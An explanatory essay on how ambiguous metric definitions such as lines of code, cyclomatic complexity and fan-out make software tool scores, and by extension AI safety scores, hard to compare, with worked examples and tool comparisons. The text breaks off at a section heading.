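# Ambiguous metric definitions and the comparability of AI safety scores across developers

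## What makes a metric ambiguous, and when can two scores be compared?

A metric is a rule that assigns a number to a thing. Software engineers use metrics to describe programs, such as by their length, how many branches they have, or how many other units each unit calls. AI developers use them to describe models, for instance by the share of harmful requests a model refuses. In both fields, people interpret the number by the metric's name, which often doesn't specify what to count. Two tools can report different "lines of code" for the same file, and two AI companies can publish "refusal rates" that they measured differently.

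Software engineers met this problem decades before AI developers did. In *Do internal software quality tools measure validated metrics?*, Nilson, Antinyan and Gren (2019) note that one metric can be measured in several ways. Fan-out, for example, is the number of other units that a unit of code calls, but it is unclear whether a tool should count unique calls or all calls. Cyclomatic complexity is roughly the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one, but a switch statement, which picks one of several branches, could count as one decision or as one for each case. A count of lines of code may or may not include comments.

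That remark comes from the paper's discussion, and the study did not measure it. Nilson and colleagues drew 30 metrics that somebody had tried to validate from 292 research papers. They kept the 12 that correlated consistently with qualities such as maintainability and that a programmer could act on to improve the code. They then picked six of more than 130 code-analysis tools and checked how many of the 12 metrics each one offered. The best tool, Understand, had six of the 12 among its 102 metrics, while SonarQube had none among its 59. The method section also mentions checking whether the tools agree with one another on open-source projects, but the paper gives no results from this check. The list of 12 could not have shown much about the remark either, because it leaves out lines of code and cyclomatic complexity, and the paper's table shows fan-out for only one of the six tools.

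The study ran into this problem too, though. Some tools offered a metric under a different name from the one in the research literature, and the researchers counted these as matches even though they could not tell whether the toolmakers had followed the original design or changed it.

### From a name to a number

The statistician W. Edwards Deming described an operational definition as "a procedure agreed upon for translation of a concept into measurement". Here the term means the full procedure that produces a number, including what is counted, how it is counted, and the code used. A metric name is ambiguous when it fits several operational definitions that give different numbers.

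A metric can be ambiguous even when it has a formula. Goulão and Brito e Abreu (2011), in *An overview of metrics-based approaches to support software components reusability assessment*, discuss a metric for how much of a software component its users use, calculated by dividing the number of services in use by the number offered. But "service" covers public functions, data structures and any other public resource that a given design language can express, so two programmers who implement the same formula will count different things. Another metric they discuss expresses a component's use of resources as a percentage of total capacity. If the resource is memory, this leaves open whether to measure average or peak use, and whether the total includes memory the operating system has already taken.

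Measurement scientists call the uncertainty that such gaps leave "definitional uncertainty". The international vocabulary of metrology, which the committee JCGM maintains, defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in the definition of the quantity. A better instrument cannot, in practice, reduce the total uncertainty below this level, because this part comes from the definition. Chemists routinely deal with this problem. *Metrological Traceability in Chemical Measurement* (Ellison and Williams, 2019) gives the example of "extractable lead", a quantity that cannot be defined without specifying the conditions of extraction.

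Park (1992), in *Software Size Measurement*, warned that readers could easily misunderstand a report of "163,000 source code instructions" by a factor of three or more. Park argued that people should know from a definition exactly what the count includes and leaves out, and that someone else should be able to repeat the measurement and get the same result.

An AI score depends on more components than a line count does. It usually starts from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A harness runs the benchmark. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, describes the harness as the infrastructure that supplies instructions and tools, runs the tasks, records the steps, grades the outputs and aggregates the results. If the model has to act in steps, it also needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools and passes their results back. Testing an "agent"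 means testing the model and the scaffold together. A judge decides whether an answer counts as a success or as harmful. The judge may be a person, a rule that searches for certain words, or another language model. Developers publish many of the resulting scores in system cards, their reports on a model's tests and risks.

The last part of a metric's definition is the aggregation rule, which turns single attempts into one score and is easy to overlook. If a model succeeds at a task 75% of the time and makes three independent attempts, Anthropic calculates the chance that all three succeed as 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Either result could naturally be called a "success rate", even though the model and its answers are the same in both calculations.

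The field has not settled its basic vocabulary either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) as a guide for outside testers. A footnote explains that the guide uses "evaluation" for a set of tests, while others call this a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole activity. In January 2026, the US standards institute, NIST, asked for comments on draft guidance. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge".

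### Ambiguity, disclosed difference, random variation and invalidity

An invented case shows how a metric can be ambiguous despite good documentation, and why two scores may not be comparable even if every developer publishes its rules.

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each report the size of a billing program. Alder reports 1,200 lines of code, counting every line in the file, including comments and blank lines. Birch reports 900, counting only lines that contain code. If both publish their counting rules, readers know what each number means but still can't tell which program is longer. By Birch's rule, Alder's program has 1,000 lines and is the longer one if 200 of its lines are comments or blanks, but it has only 700 and is the shorter one if 500 are. To compare the two programs, Alder would have to release how many of its lines contain code, or someone would have to recount.

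Here the two procedures share a name, but the difference between them is disclosed. Disclosure is still useful because readers then know not to subtract one score from the other, and a third party knows what to recount. Without it, readers face what *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of AI safety benchmarks, describes as "false comparability".

Two scores can be comparable even when they come from different procedures. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, imagine a test for toxic speech in Canada, where English and French are both official languages. The testers need one definition of toxic speech but different prompts and grading for each language, because a single English procedure would measure toxic speech in French badly. Using the same procedure can also make a comparison worthless. This happens when a company runs the same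 benchmark on an old and a new version of its system, but the new version's training data contains the benchmark's questions.

Two scores can be compared only if the procedures behind them estimate the same quantity, which statisticians call the estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a claim that a new drug beats an old one, based on two-year survival on the new drug and three-year survival on the old. Nobody would accept that claim, even if both figures were accurate, because they estimate different things. A larger trial would not fix this.

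Larger trials reduce random variation in a score, but they don't resolve ambiguity about what the score measures. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, even at the setting that is supposed to remove randomness from its choice of words, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions. If a model fails on 30% of 1,000 independent attempts, the usual 95% interval is about 3 percentage points either way, and 4,000 attempts would halve it. NIST has demonstrated more refined statistical models of this uncertainty on 22 language models and three benchmarks. But no number of attempts would close the gap between 42% and 98% in the example above, because that gap comes from the aggregation rule. Two companies can therefore each report a narrow interval around a score while measuring different quantities.

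Anthropic warns that ambiguity in a task's wording "becomes noise in metrics". It mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, which found a task that asks for a script without saying where to save it, although the test that grades the task looks in one particular place. The resulting error may be systematic rather than random, because a model that habitually saves its scripts in that place will pass every time, while one that habitually saves them elsewhere will always fail.

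A metric can also be precisely defined but invalid, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of defining misbehavior as any response that contains the word "hibiscus". Two laboratories applying this definition to the same responses would get the same count, and the count would satisfy both of Park's requirements, but it has no bearing on safety. Invalidity is harder to spot in less absurd metrics. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading when the link between a test and the ability it is meant to capture is weak. According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), one way to lose sight of this link is to confuse the metric with the criterion it stands for. If "safe" simply means "scored well on the safety metric",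 there is no separate standard for judging the metric.

Ambiguity can also weaken the case for a metric's validity. When researchers show that fan-out predicts defects, their evidence is for fan-out as they counted it. A tool that counts it differently under the same name benefits from the metric's reputation without that evidence. The unexplained renamings that Nilson and colleagues found therefore matter to their question about validation, even though they had no numbers on disagreement between tools.

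### Same value, same ranking, same decision

Ellison and Williams define comparability as the ability to compare results meaningfully wherever they come from. Two scores are comparable in this sense if the difference between them reflects the things measured rather than the method of measurement. How closely the methods must agree depends on what the reader wants to do with the scores, so it helps to ask three separate questions about any two procedures, P and Q, that share a metric name.

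- **Same value:** do P and Q give each thing the same number, within random variation?
- **Same ranking:** whenever P puts one thing above another, does Q do so too?
- **Same decision:** would someone who acts on the scores, by picking the best system or refusing any system above a limit, act the same way with either?

Two measurement procedures can lead to different conclusions only if they give different scores, and the pattern of those differences matters more than their size. The invented figures below show the number of harmful responses per 100 requests for three AI systems. Lower is better, and a buyer rejects any system that scores above 25.

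| System | Procedure P | Q adds 5 to every score | Q adds 10 to every score | Q's error differs by system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 | 20 | 28 |
| B | 18 | 23 | 28 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 35 | 40 | 24 |

With a constant offset of 5, every value is wrong by P's standard, but the order is still A, B, C, and the buyer still accepts A and B and refuses C. An offset of 10 also keeps the order, because any constant cancels when one score is subtracted from another, but it pushes B over the limit. A buyer who knew about the offset could restore the original decisions by moving the limit to 35.

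The last column shows a worse case, in which Q adds 18 to A's score and 2 to B's but subtracts 6 from C's. The order is now B, C, A, and the buyer refuses the system that is safest under P while accepting the one that is most dangerous under P. Changing the limit can't fix this. In general, two systems change places when the difference between their errors is larger than the gap between their scores and in the opposite direction. A and C are 20 points apart under P, and Q's errors for them differ by 24. When two systems have nearly equal scores, a small difference in errors is therefore enough to swap them. Random variation alone can also swap them, so a reversal between near-ties is weak evidence that the definitions differ.

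Uneven errors of this kind occur in AI testing. A judge may be more lenient towards one model's style of answer than another's, and Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. They add that standardising the whole set-up does not prevent these errors, because a shared judge can still make more mistakes on one model than on another.

A constant offset is harmless only if all the systems being compared are tested with the same procedure. Suppose A's developer tests A with the version of Q that adds 10 and publishes a score of 20, while B's developer tests B with P and publishes 18. B looks safer, although either procedure would rank A as safer if applied to both systems. A reader could correct for this by subtracting 10 from A's score, but only if somebody had run both procedures on the same system to find the offset and had reason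 to think it was the same for other systems.

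## How can tools disagree when they count the same lines, branches and calls?

The invented function below, in the style of the programming language C, calculates the price of sending a parcel. Suppose a file contains only this function.

```c
/* Work out the price of a parcel,
   in cents. */
int price(int zone, int weight, int express)
{
    int total = 0;

    // Heavy express parcels cost extra.
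    if (express && weight > 20) {
        total = add_fee(total, 500);
    }

    switch (zone) {
    case 1:
        total = add_fee(total, 300);
        break;
    case 2:
        total = add_fee(total, 700);
        break;
    case 3:
        total = total + look_up(weight);
        break;
    case 4:
        total = 0;   // staff parcels go free
        break;
    default:
        total = -1;  // unknown zone
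    }

    return total;
}
```

Text between `/*` and `*/`, or after `//` on a line, is a comment, which is a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The `if` adds a surcharge when a parcel is both express and heavy (`&&` means "and"). The `switch` then jumps to the `case` that matches the parcel's zone, or to `default` if none does, and each `break` leaves the switch. The function `price` calls two others, `add_fee` from three places and `look_up` from one.

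### Lines of code

The file has 30 physical lines. Three are blank, so a count of non-blank lines gives 27. Another three contain only comments, which leaves 24 lines with code.

Lines of code never had a single original definition, and software engineers have used the term for several of these counts. As Tashtoush, Al-Maolegi and Arkok recount in *The Correlation among Software Complexity Metrics with Case Study* (2014), Boehm in 1981 counted executable lines, data declarations and comments, which would give 27 here. Conte and colleagues in 1986 counted every line except comments and blanks, which would give 24. Also in 1986, Jones listed six counting methods that differed over things such as data declarations, comments and job control language, the instructions that tell a mainframe how to run a program.

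Each rule suits some purpose. Anyone can reproduce a count of physical lines with a text editor. Comments take work to write and keep up to date, so a manager estimating labour has a reason to include them. A researcher who wants to know how much of a program could fail has a reason to leave them out, since comments aren't executed.

The line count also depends on where a tool starts counting. The comment at the top describes `price` but is outside the function, so a tool that measures from the function's first line to its closing brace counts 28 physical lines instead of 30.

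All of these counts depend on layout. If a programmer put each of the four numbered cases on a single line, the program would behave the same way, but its 24 lines of code would shrink to 16. *MetricHaven* (El-Sharkawy, Krafczyk and Schmid, 2019) notes that Jones recommended counting statements, the individual instructions in a program, for this reason. Engineers often call this count "logical lines of code".

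A count of statements doesn't change with the code's layout, but it still depends on what counts as a statement. `price` contains 12 semicolons, which end most statements in C. Adding the `if` and the `switch`, which don't end in a semicolon, makes 14. Leaving out `int total = 0;` because it declares a variable makes 13. MetricHaven, which El-Sharkawy and colleagues built, counts statements as its measure of "lines of code", so its figure for `price` would be much closer to 14 than to 24.

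SonarQube avoids some of this confusion by giving its counts different names. SonarSource's documentation, *Understanding measures and metrics*, defines "lines" as physical lines and "lines of code" as lines with at least one character that is neither white space nor part of a comment. By these definitions, the example has 30 lines and 24 lines of code. The definition of "statements" is less helpful because "The number of statements" doesn't specify what counts as one.

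SonarQube also counts 5 comment lines in `price`. Two of them also contain code and are included in both counts, so the 24 lines of code and 5 comment lines add up to 29, although the file has only 27 non-blank lines.

SonarSource's documentation is ambiguous about how to calculate the share of a file that is comments. The formula divides comment lines by the sum of "lines" and comment lines. If "lines" means what it does a few rows earlier, `price` scores 5/35, or 14%, and a file with only comments would score 50%. But SonarSource says such a file scores 100%, which is correct only if "lines" here means lines of code. In that case, `price` scores 5/29, or 17%.

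Lizard, a free analyser for more than 20 languages, reports a figure called "nloc", which its developers explain as "lines of code without comments". A reader can't tell from that phrase alone whether the count includes blank lines. Other tools print several sizes at once. *Software Metrics and Multi-lingual Code* lists four totals from a single tool for one set of small C programs, ranging from 124 to 220.

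### Cyclomatic complexity

McCabe (1976) introduced cyclomatic complexity in *A Complexity Measure* because he wanted a better guide than length to which parts of a program would be hard to test and maintain. A program of only 50 lines, with 25 `if` statements in a row, can have 33.5 million different paths through it (2 to the power of 25). But the number of paths is not a practical measure either, because a program with a loop can have infinitely many. McCabe therefore counted only as many paths as are needed to generate all the others.

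To find that number, one draws the program as a graph. Each node is a block of code that always runs straight through, and each edge is a possible move from one block to the next. McCabe's formula is then

V(G) = E − N + 2P

where E is the number of edges, N the number of nodes, and P the number of separate routines in the graph. Graph theorists already had a "cyclomatic number", E − N + P, which counts independent circuits in a graph where every node can reach every other. A program runs from an entry to an exit and doesn't form a circuit, so McCabe imagined one extra edge from the exit back to the entry of each routine. That turns P into 2P.

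If we treat the `if` in `price` as one test for now, the graph has nine nodes: the opening block with that test, the surcharge, the switch, its five branches (four cases and the default) and the final `return`. Three edges connect the opening block, the surcharge and the switch, five lead from the switch to its branches, and five lead from the branches to the `return`, for a total of 13. So V(G) = 13 − 9 + 2 = 6.

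This graph has ten paths, since a parcel either gets the surcharge or doesn't and then takes one of five branches, but only six are independent. For example, adding the edges in "surcharge, zone 1" to those in "no surcharge, zone 2" and subtracting those in "no surcharge, zone 1" leaves exactly the edges of "surcharge, zone 2". You can rebuild the other paths outside the basic set in the same way.

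Drawing graphs is tedious, so McCabe proved that the complexity of a structured program equals its number of decisions plus one. Most tools use a version of this shortcut. *Metrics Explained*, from the code-quality rating company TIOBE, calls the original definition "quite abstract" and loosely defines the metric as "The decision count plus one". Tools disagree because each has to define what counts as a decision.

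#### Does "and" count?

In C, the computer checks the second half of an `&&` only if the first half is true. A programmer could therefore replace the `if` in `price` with two nested ones, first testing `express` and then `weight > 20`, without changing what the function does. A tool that counts `if` but not `&&` would give the original version 6 and the nested version 7, while a tool that counts both would give 7 for either version. The graph also gives 7 if each condition has its own node, because it then has 10 nodes and 15 edges, and 15 − 10 + 2 = 7.

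McCabe used this argument in 1976 and counted "c1 AND c2" as two. In a later report for the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST), he called the number of conditions a better indicator of complexity than the number of predicates, the complete tests inside an `if`. But his 1976 proof of the shortcut is about predicates, and `express && weight > 20` is a single predicate. Applying the theorem as stated therefore gives 6, while following McCabe's practice gives 7. This is why Aivosto's *Complexity metrics*, the help page for a Visual Basic analyser, calls both versions "original".

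The lower count has some merit too, because it follows the statements a programmer sees on the page, and a short compound test may be easier to read than two nested ones. But it misses paths. *Cyclomatic Complexity*, from the PHP analyser PDepend, acknowledges this and introduces a second variant to count the missed paths.

#### Does a switch count once or once per case?

McCabe settled this in a footnote by counting a switch with N cases as N − 1 decisions, the number of `if` statements needed to replace it. N has to include the default for this to work. The National Bureau of Standards report makes this clearer with a drawing of a switch that has three outcomes and adds two decisions. The switch in `price` has five outcomes, so it adds four. A reader who took N to be the number of `case` labels would add only three.

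McCabe's own rules therefore give `price` a complexity of 7: one to start with, one for the `if`, one for the `&&` and four for the switch.

The other rule counts the whole switch as one decision, which gives 4, or 3 if the `&&` doesn't count. This rule may be partly based on an exception in the same paper. McCabe advised programmers to keep each module's complexity to 10 or less, but allowed a long list of independent cases to exceed the limit because the limit seemed unreasonable there. Counting the switch once makes a similar allowance in the metric itself. Aivosto justifies the rule by saying that many switches are simple enough to consider as one decision.

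Which rule is better depends on what the number is for. The National Bureau of Standards report uses complexity as a minimum number of test paths. For that purpose 3 is too low, since three tests can't reach five branches. A team looking for hard-to-read functions may still prefer the lower number, because a reader can look at one case at a time. But the lower number no longer measures the number of independent paths, which is McCabe's quantity.

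A reader can convert one count into the other if the number of cases is available. *Add Support for Modified Cyclomatic Complexity*, a support thread for the C and C++ checker PC-lint Plus, gives a formula that subtracts the number of switch cases and adds the number of switch statements. For `price`, this gives 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. But the user who had asked for it could not apply it yet, because version 2.0 of PC-lint Plus didn't provide the number of cases.

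Tool makers also disagree about which rule is McCabe's. Lizard's *Theory* describes the tool's default as mostly compatible with McCabe, except that it counts the cases and not the switch. Lizard offers a separate option for counting strictly by McCabe's definition. But counting the cases is very nearly what McCabe's footnote prescribes. PMD's *Index of code metrics* describes that tool's standard version as complying with the original definition, yet this version adds one for every `break`, `continue` and `throw`. Read literally, that rule would add four to a Java version of `price` for its four `break` statements. A `break` offers no choice of path, so it adds nothing under McCabe's formula.

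#### Does the default count?

A default branch or an `else` adds nothing to the count under McCabe's rules, because the "plus one" already covers one way through the function. Aivosto and PDepend follow this rule.

SonarQube counts the default in C but doesn't list it among the keywords it counts in Java. Since it counts `&&` in both languages, it gives `price` a complexity of 8 in C and 7 in a direct Java translation. SonarSource doesn't explain the difference. Counting the default could be defended because it is another block of code to read and test. But deleting the default from the C version lowers the score to 7, even though a parcel with an unknown zone still has its own path past the switch.

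SonarQube's complexity scores are hard to compare across languages, even though they come from one tool, because its counting rules differ by language. For Visual Basic .NET, it also counts keywords such as `Exit`, `Stop` and `Throw`, which leave a section of code without offering a choice.

#### Smaller differences

Tools differ in how they count switch cases that share the same code. MathWorks' *Cyclomatic Complexity*, for the Polyspace analyser, gives the example of a switch with five labels, where the first three lead to one `break` and the last two lead to the end of the switch. Polyspace counts a case only if a `break` follows it, and scores the example as 2. A tool that counts every label would score it as 6. Verifysoft's *Measurement of McCabe Metrics with Testwell CMT++ and CMTJava* counts neighbouring labels once if there is no code between them, which would give 3. Merging labels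 makes sense if the metric is about paths, because labels that lead to the same code don't create separate branches, while counting each label makes sense if a tester has to try every value.

Tools also count infinite loops differently. Aivosto adds nothing for a loop without a condition, since it involves no decision. MathWorks adds one for any `for` or `while`, including infinite loops. Lizard's developers agree with Aivosto in principle but list their own tool's behaviour as an open issue.

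Tools even start counting from different values. McCabe's minimum complexity is 1, for a function with a single path. The tool Succinct Code Counter counts only the branches, so it gives many files a complexity of 0, as Lefever, Cai and colleagues found in *On the Lack of Consensus Among Technical Debt Detection Tools* (2021).

C programs add another difficulty because programmers can mark passages that the compiler includes only in some versions of the program. Lizard doesn't process these markings, although it has an option to skip the alternative passages. SonarQube may analyse the same shared file several times, with different results, and it stores the largest value of each measure. When El-Sharkawy and colleagues implemented a published metric that counts such optional blocks, they programmed two versions because its inventors hadn't specified whether an "else" part was a separate block.

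#### What the tools would report

Understand, the tool that did best in the study by Nilson and colleagues, offers a choice of rules. Its maker, SciTools, lists "Cyclomatic", "Strict" and "Modified" complexity in *McCabe*, and mentions a fourth version, "Strict Modified", that combines the last two. According to Aivosto, "strict" complexity usually counts logical operators, and "modified" complexity usually counts a switch once. Applying the documented rules to `price` by hand gives the following results.

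| What adds to the count | Complexity of `price` | Where the rule appears |
|---|---|---|
| `if`, whole switch | 3 | Understand "Modified" |
| `if`, `&&`, whole switch | 4 | Understand "Strict Modified"; Lizard with its "modified" option |
| `if`, each case | 6 | Understand "Cyclomatic"; Polyspace |
| `if`, `&&`, each case | 7 | McCabe's practice; Understand "Strict"; Lizard by default; SonarQube for Java |
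| `if`, `&&`, each case, default | 8 | SonarQube for C |

The version that Understand calls simply "Cyclomatic" is not the one McCabe used in practice. That one goes by the name "Strict".

Aivosto advises readers to pick whichever variant suits them, because all three that its tool offers are "heavily correlated". That may be true across a large program, but the choice of rule can still change which of two functions counts as more complex. A function with four separate `if` statements, no logical operators and no switch has a complexity of 5 under every rule in the table. `price` is more complex than that function under the rules that score it 6, 7 or 8, and less complex under those that score it 3 or 4.

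These differences can also change whether a function passes a limit. If the parcel company grew to eight zones, with a case for each, `price` would score 10 under the plain count, which just meets McCabe's limit. Counting the `&&` would raise the score to 11, over the limit, while counting the switch once would lower it to 3 or 4. Lizard would score it 11 but issue no warning, because its default threshold is 15. A team that takes its limit from one tool and its scores from another may therefore enforce a stricter or looser rule than it intended.

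oliver... (2016), in *csharpsquid:S1541*, a post to SonarQube's discussion group, asked why the tool gave a short C# method a complexity of 11, above the recommended limit of 10, when it should have been 5. The method had one `if` and a switch with three cases and a default. Starting at one and adding the `if` and the three cases gives 5. Adding the default and the method's five `return` statements gives 11, which may be what the tool did. SonarSource's current list for C# doesn't include `return`, so the same method should now score 5 or 6, depending on whether the default counts as a "switch case". Aivosto notes that versions of its analyser before 8.0 didn't count the branches that handle errors. Different versions of a tool may therefore give the same code different scores.

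#### From a function to a file

Most programs have more than one function, so their total complexity also depends on the aggregation rule. McCabe's paper gives an example in which a main routine of complexity 1 calls two others, of complexity 2 and 3. The formula with P = 3 gives the collection a complexity of 6, the sum of the three. SonarQube also basically adds up the complexities of the functions. TIOBE and Aivosto subtract the number of functions from that sum and add one, which gives 4.

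The sum is useful for testing, because the National Bureau of Standards report calls for six tests to integrate those three routines. The advantage of the lower figure is that it stays the same when a programmer splits a function in two, whereas the sum goes up by one with each split. The tool Understand offers the sum, the maximum and the average. A file with these three routines could therefore have a "complexity" of 6, 4, 3 or 2, even if everyone agreed on the complexity of each routine.

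### Fan-out

The function `price` contains four calls to two functions, so its fan-out is 2 if a tool counts unique functions and 4 if it counts every call.

Both ways of counting are reasonable. Counting unique functions measures how many other pieces of code a programmer has to know about to understand `price`, while counting every call measures how many places might need a change if someone changed how `add_fee` works.

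Tools can also differ on whether they count calls to library functions, which come with the language or from an outside supplier. If `look_up` were a library function and the tool left it out, the fan-out of `price` would drop to 1 or 3. Leaving library calls out makes sense for a team that worries about changes to its own code, since a standard library rarely changes, but a team that has to move its program to another system has more reason to include them.

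The unit can also be larger than a function. Archinaut, one of the tools Lefever and colleagues tested, reports fan-out for whole files, based on the other files each one depends on. If `add_fee` and `look_up` were both in one other file, the file containing `price` would have a fan-out of 1 by such a count, however many times it called them.

All of these rules count connections between pieces of code, whereas the best-known version of the metric measured how information moves through a program. Sallie Henry and Dennis Kafura's *Software Structure Metrics Based on Information Flow* (1981) defined a procedure's fan-out as the number of information flows from it to other procedures, plus the number of shared data structures it updates. It defined fan-in as the number of flows into the procedure, plus the number of shared data structures it reads.

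Calls often carry information, but a count of outgoing calls misses other flows. `price` returns its result to whichever function called it, and Henry and Kafura would count that as a flow out of `price` if the caller used the result. Information can also pass between two procedures when one writes to a shared table that the other reads, even if neither calls the other. A tool that counts calls therefore measures something simpler than the original quantity, whether it reports 2 or 4.

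The replacement is appealing because calls are easy to find in source code, while tracing data through a large program is hard. El-Sharkawy and colleagues made this substitution openly. They describe fan-in and fan-out as metrics designed to trace how data is processed, and define three variations for their own tool. The simplest counts connections between functions.

Small differences in fan-out can become large ones when the number goes into a formula. Henry and Kafura calculated the complexity of a procedure as

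length × (fan-in × fan-out)²

Fan-in times fan-out is the number of ways to pair a source of information with a destination. Squaring that product reflects the belief that complexity grows faster than the number of connections.

Suppose `price` has a fan-in of 3 and a tool uses its count of calls as the fan-out in this formula. If the tool counts each function once, the squared factor is (3 × 2)² = 36. If it counts every call, the factor is (3 × 4)² = 144, because doubling the fan-out quadruples the result. If `look_up` is a library function and the tool ignores it, the two figures become 9 and 81. The four readings of "fan-out" therefore produce factors that differ by up to 16 times.

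The formula also needs a length, which is 24 or 30 lines depending on which lines are counted. Counting 24 lines of code and only unique functions gives `price` a complexity of 864. Counting all 30 physical lines and every call gives 4,320.

The choice of counting rule can also change a ranking. A function that has the same fan-in as `price` and calls three different functions once each has a fan-out of 3 under both rules, and its squared factor is 81. The squared factor for `price` is 36 under one rule and 144 under the other, so `price` ranks below that function or above it depending on the rule. The order reverses because the fan-out of `price` is 2 under one rule and 4 under the other. Squaring then turns a difference of one call into a factor of about two, so a reader who sees only the final figures has little reason to suspect that the order depends on a counting rule.

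## Do the differences between software metric tools change any conclusion?

In *Comparing Software Metrics Tools* (2008), Lincke, Lundberg and Löwe ran ten tools on the same three Java programs and collected nine metrics that describe classes. A class is the basic unit of a Java program and bundles data with the functions, called methods, that work on it.

Some metrics hardly depended on the tool. For example, the tools agreed on the number of children, meaning the classes that inherit directly from a given class, in two of the three programs. Children are easy to count in Java because a child class must name its parent. The tools disagreed widely on coupling, which is roughly the number of other classes that a class is connected to. In one program, the average ranged from 1.0 to 17.6, depending on the tool. Someone using the lowest figure would think the classes were nearly independent of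 one another, while someone using the highest would think a typical class was tied to more than a dozen others.

Line counts also varied, with the tools measuring one class in a 76-line file as 30, 50, 59 or 64 lines long. Each figure could be correct, since the tools may have started counting at the class instead of the top of the file, left out comments and blank lines, or counted statements instead of lines.

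The researchers traced the disagreements to two causes, scope and interpretation. Scope is how much code a tool analyzes, for example whether it includes the libraries that a program uses. Interpretation is how the tool applies the metric's definition. Both can affect coupling scores. As with fan-out, the score depends on whether the tool counts library code. It also depends on whether the tool counts any mention of another class as a connection, or only a call to one of its methods.

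### Which classes would a programmer fix?

To see whether these differences matter in practice, Lincke, Lundberg and Löwe combined five of the metrics into a simple model of maintainability. They used it with four of the tools to list the ten classes in a program that would be hardest to maintain. The lists differed by up to 80%. In the worst case, a team that switched tools would have found only two of its original ten classes on the new list.

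The tools agreed more on which class was worst. All four ranked the same class worst in one program, and three of the four did in another. The worst class may have been far worse than the next, while the classes further down the ranking were probably closer together.

The study covered only three programs, and the rankings depend on the researchers' own model, so the 80% shows that large changes can happen but may not be typical. The researchers also had no correct values to compare the tools with, so they could show that the tools' results differ but not which tool is right. Some of the differences may come from bugs, which a toolmaker could fix without settling what the metric means.

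### Later comparisons

Aversano and Tortorella (2018), in *Assessing the Impact of Measurement Tools on Software Mantainability Evaluation*, ran a similar test. They looked most closely at a Java program called SimMetrics, for which five tools gave these results:

| | Metrics | Stan4j | JArchitect | CodePro | Understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes and interfaces | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 | 47 |
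| Lines of code | 2,238 | 2,467 | 1,191 | 2,238 | 2,237 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1.63 | 1.36 | 1.86 | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| Number of children | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Lack of cohesion | 0.28 | 5.49 | 0.28 | not measured | 46.46 |

Three of the tools gave line counts within one line of each other, while JArchitect reported about half as many lines. The last row, on lack of cohesion, is the most confusing. A class lacks cohesion if its methods have little to do with one another, but the tools don't seem to use the same unit for this, since 0.28 looks like a fraction and 46.46 looks like a percentage.

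Aversano and Tortorella then combined such metrics into a maintainability score, where higher is better. SimMetrics scored 2.77 with JArchitect's measurements, about 2.0 with those from Metrics and Stan4j, and about 1.6 with those from CodePro and Understand. The researchers attribute the high JArchitect score to its low line count, so a counting rule made the same program look easier to maintain. The lowest scores may be partly due to missing inputs, because CodePro doesn't measure cohesion and Understand lacks two other metrics in the model.

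The effect varied by program. When the researchers extended the test to 20 programs, Metrics and JArchitect gave nearly the same scores for some, including iReport, EasyMock and Judo, so a reader couldn't convert one tool's scores into the other's by adding a constant.

In the magazine *ERCIM News*, Kochberger, Haindl and colleagues compared 12 tools. They wanted to know whether complexity metrics could measure how well obfuscation works. Obfuscation is deliberately making code hard to understand so that attackers can't copy or tamper with it. They ran the tools on test programs, either whole or piece by piece, to see which lines raised a score. Six tools scored the cyclomatic complexity of one example, a Python `try`–`except` block, which runs some code and specifies what to do if it fails.

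Line counts varied least between tools in this comparison too, although a few tools still diverged significantly. For the other metrics, some results were so far apart that Kochberger and colleagues considered them incomparable. These metrics included cyclomatic complexity, Halstead's measures (which count a program's operators and operands) and the "maintainability index". The index is a weighted combination of the other two and the line count, so disagreements about any of the three affect it too. Kochberger and colleagues don't quantify the gaps, but they recommend always naming the tool along with the metric.

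In the largest of these comparisons, Lefever and colleagues ran six tools on 14,795 files from ten Java projects to find "technical debt", meaning code that is hard to maintain because of flaws in how it was written. For each pair of measures, they calculated the correlation across all files and counted how many files appeared in both top-20 lists. They then divided every complexity score by the file's length and repeated the comparison. The table gives averages over the ten projects.

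| Measures compared | Correlation | Files shared by the top 20s | Correlation, per line | Files shared, per line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size: DV8 and Succinct Code Counter | 1.00 | 19.9 | | |
| Size: Designite and Structure101 | 0.95 | 15.7 | | |
| Complexity: Designite and Succinct Code Counter | 0.91 | 13.5 | 0.50 | 2.9 |
| Complexity: Designite and Structure101 | 0.66 | 12.7 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

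Even the size counts, which agree best, can differ by more than a factor of two. In one file of 7,631 physical lines, DV8 counted 5,991 lines, Designite 6,301 and Structure101 13,533. The researchers couldn't explain the highest figure. Structure101 analyzes the compiled program rather than the source text, so its "size" may be a count of something other than source lines.

The last row of the table is weaker evidence of ambiguity than it looks, because Structure101's measure, "fat", counts dependencies between the methods in a file and has little to do with cyclomatic complexity. The row above it is a fairer test, because Designite and Succinct Code Counter are both described as measuring something like McCabe's metric. On average, their lists of the 20 most complex files had 13 or 14 files in common, but only about three after accounting for file length.

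The counting rules may partly explain that drop. Designite's documentation defines a class's complexity as the sum of its methods' scores, each of which should be at least 1, whereas Succinct Code Counter starts from 0. A short class with 20 methods and no branches would therefore score 20 in Designite and 0 in Succinct Code Counter. Dividing each score by the class's few lines would put it near the top of Designite's list and at the bottom of the other.

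### Does a strong correlation make the choice harmless?

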